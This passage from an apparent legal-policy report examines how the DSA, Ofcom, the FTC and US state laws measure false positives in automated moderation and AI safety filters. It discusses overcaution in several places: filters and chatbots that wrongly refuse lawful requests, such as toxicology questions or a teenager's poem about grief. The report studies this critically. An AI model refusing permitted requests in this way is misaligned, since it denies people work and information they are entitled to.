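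As another safeguard, the law can't require platforms to block material if they would have to make an independent assessment of whether it is unlawful. If a court applied the same principle to AI, a state could require a filter to stop copies of a known recipe for a nerve agent, but not to judge whether a toxicology question has a legitimate purpose, which is the kind of judgment most AI safety filters make.

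The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court that hears complaints against 46 countries, has ruled on blocks that affected unrelated websites. In *Yildirim v. Turkey* (2012), the authorities blocked all of Google Sites, including an academic's unrelated page, to block one site accused of insulting the memory of Atatürk, Turkey's founder. In *Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020), a publisher's website became unavailable because it shared a numerical internet address with a blocked site of cannabis-themed folk tales. Pennsylvania's blocking orders had caused the same problem on a much larger scale.

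The judges found a violation of free expression in both cases. The complainants only had to show that the state had blocked their own sites, whereas under *Ward* an American court looks at the overall problem. Error rates may therefore matter less in the human rights court. But both blocks were indiscriminate and the national laws had weak safeguards, so the rulings don't mean that every false positive violates human rights.

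### The duty to report error rates

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year and break these indicators down by language.

At first, each platform chose its own indicators. Max Davy of the Oxford Internet Institute considered the results "essentially meaningless". Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* gives an example from Meta. In late 2024, the company's enforcement actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in one quarter, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests that Meta was wrongly removing more posts, but it doesn't show how many, because many people never appeal.

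The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced common templates, which large platforms first used for the second half of 2025. They require three figures for each automated system:

- **Accuracy** is the share of all decisions that are right.
- **Precision** is the share of removals that are right, so subtracting it from 100 percent gives the false discovery rate.
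- **Recall** is the share of violating content that the system catches.

The false-positive rate appears only in a list of examples that platforms may add. The instructions also call for recall "for automatically removed content", which is confusing because recall depends on the violating content that the system did not remove.

Accuracy is the least useful of the three. *Operationalizing Content Moderation “Accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia) points out that accuracy is unsuitable when violations are rare, and that the Act doesn't specify which dataset or reference standard to use.

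### What the platforms reported

In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the first reports from eight social media platforms. Most platforms claimed nearly perfect performance.

Suppose a platform's accuracy *a*, precision *p* and recall *r* all describe the same set of decisions. It's then possible to calculate *v*, the share of items in that set that broke the rules, and *f*, the false-positive rate:

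*v* = (1 − *a*) ÷ (1 − *r* + *r*(1 − *p*)/*p*)

*f* = *v* × *r*(1 − *p*)/*p* ÷ (1 − *v*)

The last two columns below come from these formulas, not from the platforms.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | 1.1% | 0.0003% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% | 75% | 0.6% |
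| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% | 62% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible | Impossible |

YouTube's row shows why accuracy is a misleading measure. If about 1.1 percent of the items broke the rules, a filter that removed nothing would also have been 98.9 percent accurate. About one in seven of YouTube's automated removals was wrong, but the false-positive rate was only about three in a million because the system removed so few items.

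TikTok's 62 percent suggests that the company measured performance on a set made up almost entirely of violating content. It doesn't mean that TikTok removes most innocent posts. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that automated systems handled 93.8 percent of the violating content on which TikTok acted. TikTok's recall is also 93.8 percent, so the company may have calculated it without counting violations that nobody found.

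Snapchat's figures for accuracy, precision and recall can't all come from the same decisions. With a precision of 94 percent and a recall of 95 percent, accuracy can't be lower than about 89 percent, even allowing for rounding. The company may have averaged results from several systems or used different samples.

Precision is the most useful of these figures for measuring overbreadth, especially when combined with the number of removals. TikTok removed about 112 million items in those six months. If automated systems removed 93.8 percent of them and 97.6 percent of those removals were correct, automated systems wrongly removed about 2.5 million items by TikTok's own rules.

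Comparisons over time are also difficult. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok's latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth* gives an "accuracy rate" of 99.1 percent for the second half of 2024, before the templates. That figure and the later 91.8 percent may measure different things, and the later report also counted removed comments for the first time, so the drop doesn't show that TikTok's moderation got worse.

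Platforms are also hard to compare because, as Maynard notes in *Building a Cross-Platform DSA View*, each defines categories such as hate speech for itself. *Counting without accountability* (2025), the Berlin research institute HIIG's study of earlier reports, found that platforms check a reported post against their own rules before they consider the law. If the post breaks those rules, they may never determine whether it was lawful. Precision therefore can't show how much lawful speech a platform removes.

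Only four of the eight platforms broke their figures down by language, and X covered just seven of the EU's 24 official languages. The reports also conflict with a public database in which platforms must record each moderation decision, although Trujillo and colleagues say the two should in principle match. Excluding ads, YouTube reported about 30 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms, but the database contained only 170,000.

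Outside auditors check platforms' reporting, but they may not verify every figure. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* says that the largest platforms must undergo an independent audit at least once a year. These audits cover compliance with the reporting duty, so Maynard's claim that no external auditor has to verify the reported data is too strong, though auditors don't have to relabel a sample of removals. Zornetta (2026) considers audits one of the Act's most significant innovations because outsiders had long been unable to verify what platforms disclosed.

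### Using appeals as a minimum

Successful appeals are a poor way to estimate an error rate, but they can set a lower bound on it. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by Meta employees, treats each reversal as the platform's admission of a mistake.

Suppose a platform promises that no more than 3 percent of its removals will be wrong. It removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal. If every reversal corrected an error, at least 4.7 percent of the removals were wrong and the platform broke its promise. It could have kept the promise only if at least about 36.2 percent of the reversals did not correct errors, for example because the platform restored posts out of goodwill. This is true whether or not the people who appealed were typical.

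The Digital Services Act doesn't require platforms to set such a target in advance, so regulators usually have none to check results against. They do have data on many reversals. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights* (2026) says that platforms reversed about 50 million decisions in two years, including 30 percent of the 165 million that users appealed internally. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that independent dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the disputes they resolved. Those cases are probably unusual, so the 52 percent figure is weak evidence about moderation as a whole.

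Justified appeals establish only a minimum error rate, which can be far below the true rate. In the earlier example of an AI filter, they would show that at least 1.6 percent of the blocks were wrong, when the real share was 81 percent. A state therefore could not defend the filter by citing the low minimum, although a challenger could use a high minimum as evidence against it.

### Does the Digital Services Act reach AI chatbots?

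The Act covers online search engines and services that transmit or store information their users provide. A chatbot that generates its own answers doesn't fit easily into the latter group, but its search feature may count as a search engine. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, far above the threshold for the Act's strictest duties.

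As of August 2026, the European Commission's list of large services that have published reports includes no stand-alone AI chatbot. The Commission may have designated one that isn't listed yet, because a newly designated service has up to six months to publish its first report.

A chatbot built into a large platform is easier to regulate, because the platform must assess and reduce the risks of its own features. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X's use of Grok, but its concern was harmful images that Grok produced, not lawful images it refused to produce.

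Even if the Act covers a chatbot, the duty to report errors may not cover its refusals. The Act defines content moderation as action against material that users provide, and the templates are about removed content, but when a model refuses to answer, there is nothing to remove. A company could argue that blocking a user's prompt with a classifier counts as content moderation but that a refusal learned in training does not. Its false-positive count would then omit mistaken refusals that the model learned in training.

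### Ofcom's approach in the United Kingdom

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. Before it recommends automated detection in a code of practice, it must consider how accurate, effective and free from bias the technology is.

Ofcom's first codes on illegal content took effect in March 2025. They tell certain services to compare uploaded images with digital fingerprints of known child abuse material. Under the codes, these services should also strike an appropriate balance between precision and recall and have people review a suitable share of the matches. The codes set no maximum error rate. The appropriate balance depends partly on how many matches are false and how well the service catches those errors.

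In June 2025, Ofcom proposed extending automated detection to harder cases, such as fraud and previously unknown child abuse images. A service would have to use this technology only if a sufficiently accurate, effective and unbiased version was available. This condition resembles the *McCullen* inquiry into proven alternatives, except that the service would make the first assessment instead of a court.

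Ofcom can also order a service to use an accredited tool against terrorism or child abuse content. The tool must meet minimum accuracy standards that the government approves. These standards could lead to a formal test with a pass mark, which the other rules lack, but only for those two kinds of content.

The Act does not fully cover AI chatbots either. Ofcom explained in November 2024 that the Act applies if users can share a chatbot's output with other users, or if the chatbot searches several websites. As Parliament passed it, the Act largely did not cover private conversations with a chatbot that has neither feature, except for its rules on pornography.

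### The Workado case

The U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against false or unsupported claims about a product's accuracy. The case closest to AI filters involved Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as more than 98 percent accurate.

According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the company had trained or tuned the tool's model only on academic writing, although its customers mostly submitted marketing text. The tool, which an FTC official called "no better than a coin toss", was right only about 53 percent of the time on non-academic text written by AI.

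Comparing the tool to a coin toss also requires knowing how much human writing it wrongly flags. As the FTC words it, the 53 percent is the share of AI-written text that the tool correctly identified. A coin toss would wrongly flag about half of all human writing. If the tool flagged only 2 percent of it, the tool would be much better than a coin toss, though still far worse than advertised.

Workado settled, so no court ruled on the evidence. The order became final on August 28, 2025, according to MLex's *US FTC gives final approval to consent order with Workado* (2025). For up to 20 years, Workado may not make claims about how well its detection products work without competent and reliable evidence sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". It must keep that evidence and describe it on its website within a day of making a claim.

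An AI company that advertises a filter as rarely blocking legitimate requests could face a similar complaint if it tested the filter only on requests unlike those its customers send. The FTC's emphasis on timeliness is also relevant to filters that change every few months. But Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standards for such evidence are still developing.

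The FTC's approach doesn't help if a company says nothing about its filter's errors. The law doesn't require the company to measure its false positives, and requiring stricter proof for published figures may even discourage it from publishing any.

### What state AI laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Large developers must publish a framework for managing these risks, report critical safety incidents to the state, and avoid materially false statements about their risk management. None of these duties requires them to count the lawful requests their filters block.

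New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027 and follow the same general approach. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, and Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028. An audit will not reveal overblocking if it checks only whether a company followed its own safety framework and that framework covers only harm prevention.

In September 2026, California required AI companies to adopt guardrails against teen suicide and self-harm. This is the state law most likely to cause wrongful refusals, because a teenager who writes a poem about grief or asks how to help a suicidal friend may use the same words as one in danger. Law360's *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids* summarizes the requirement but doesn't mention any count of wrongful refusals.

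An earlier California law on companion chatbots, SB 243, does require companies to report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service, starting in July 2027 under the version enacted in 2025. From that count alone, the state won't know how many of those users were in danger, how many at-risk users the company missed, or whether the chatbot refused to continue the conversation. Like xAI's 10 percent increase in moderation, the count doesn't separate correct interventions from mistaken ones.

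### What a constitutional court would still need

| Rule | What it requires | What a US court would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Accuracy, precision and recall | Errors measured against the law on protected speech |
| Ofcom's codes | A suitable balance between precision and recall | A published false-positive rate |
| Workado order | Evidence for claims the company makes | Any figure, if the company makes no claim |
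| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Safety frameworks and incident reports, plus audits in Illinois | Any count of wrongful refusals |
| SB 243 | The number of crisis referrals | The share that were mistaken |

None of these rules requires a company to compare its filter with an alternative on the same requests, a comparison that a court applying strict scrutiny would need. The rules also don't separate errors caused by the law from those the company would have made anyway. An EU report might help an American challenger if it showed that a rival platform removed as much harmful material with fewer mistakes, but the platforms' definitions currently differ too much for that comparison.

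American states might not be allowed to copy the European duty. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. A state could argue that an error rate is a plain fact about a product, and courts often let governments require companies to disclose such facts. Companies would answer that deciding which refusals were wrong is a matter of opinion.

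A rule requiring companies to keep a random sample of blocked requests would avoid much of this dispute, because nobody would have to label the requests until a case arose. It would also protect the evidence from routine deletion. But some of users' most sensitive questions could stay on file for years, so the sample should be small and the state should strictly limit who can see it.
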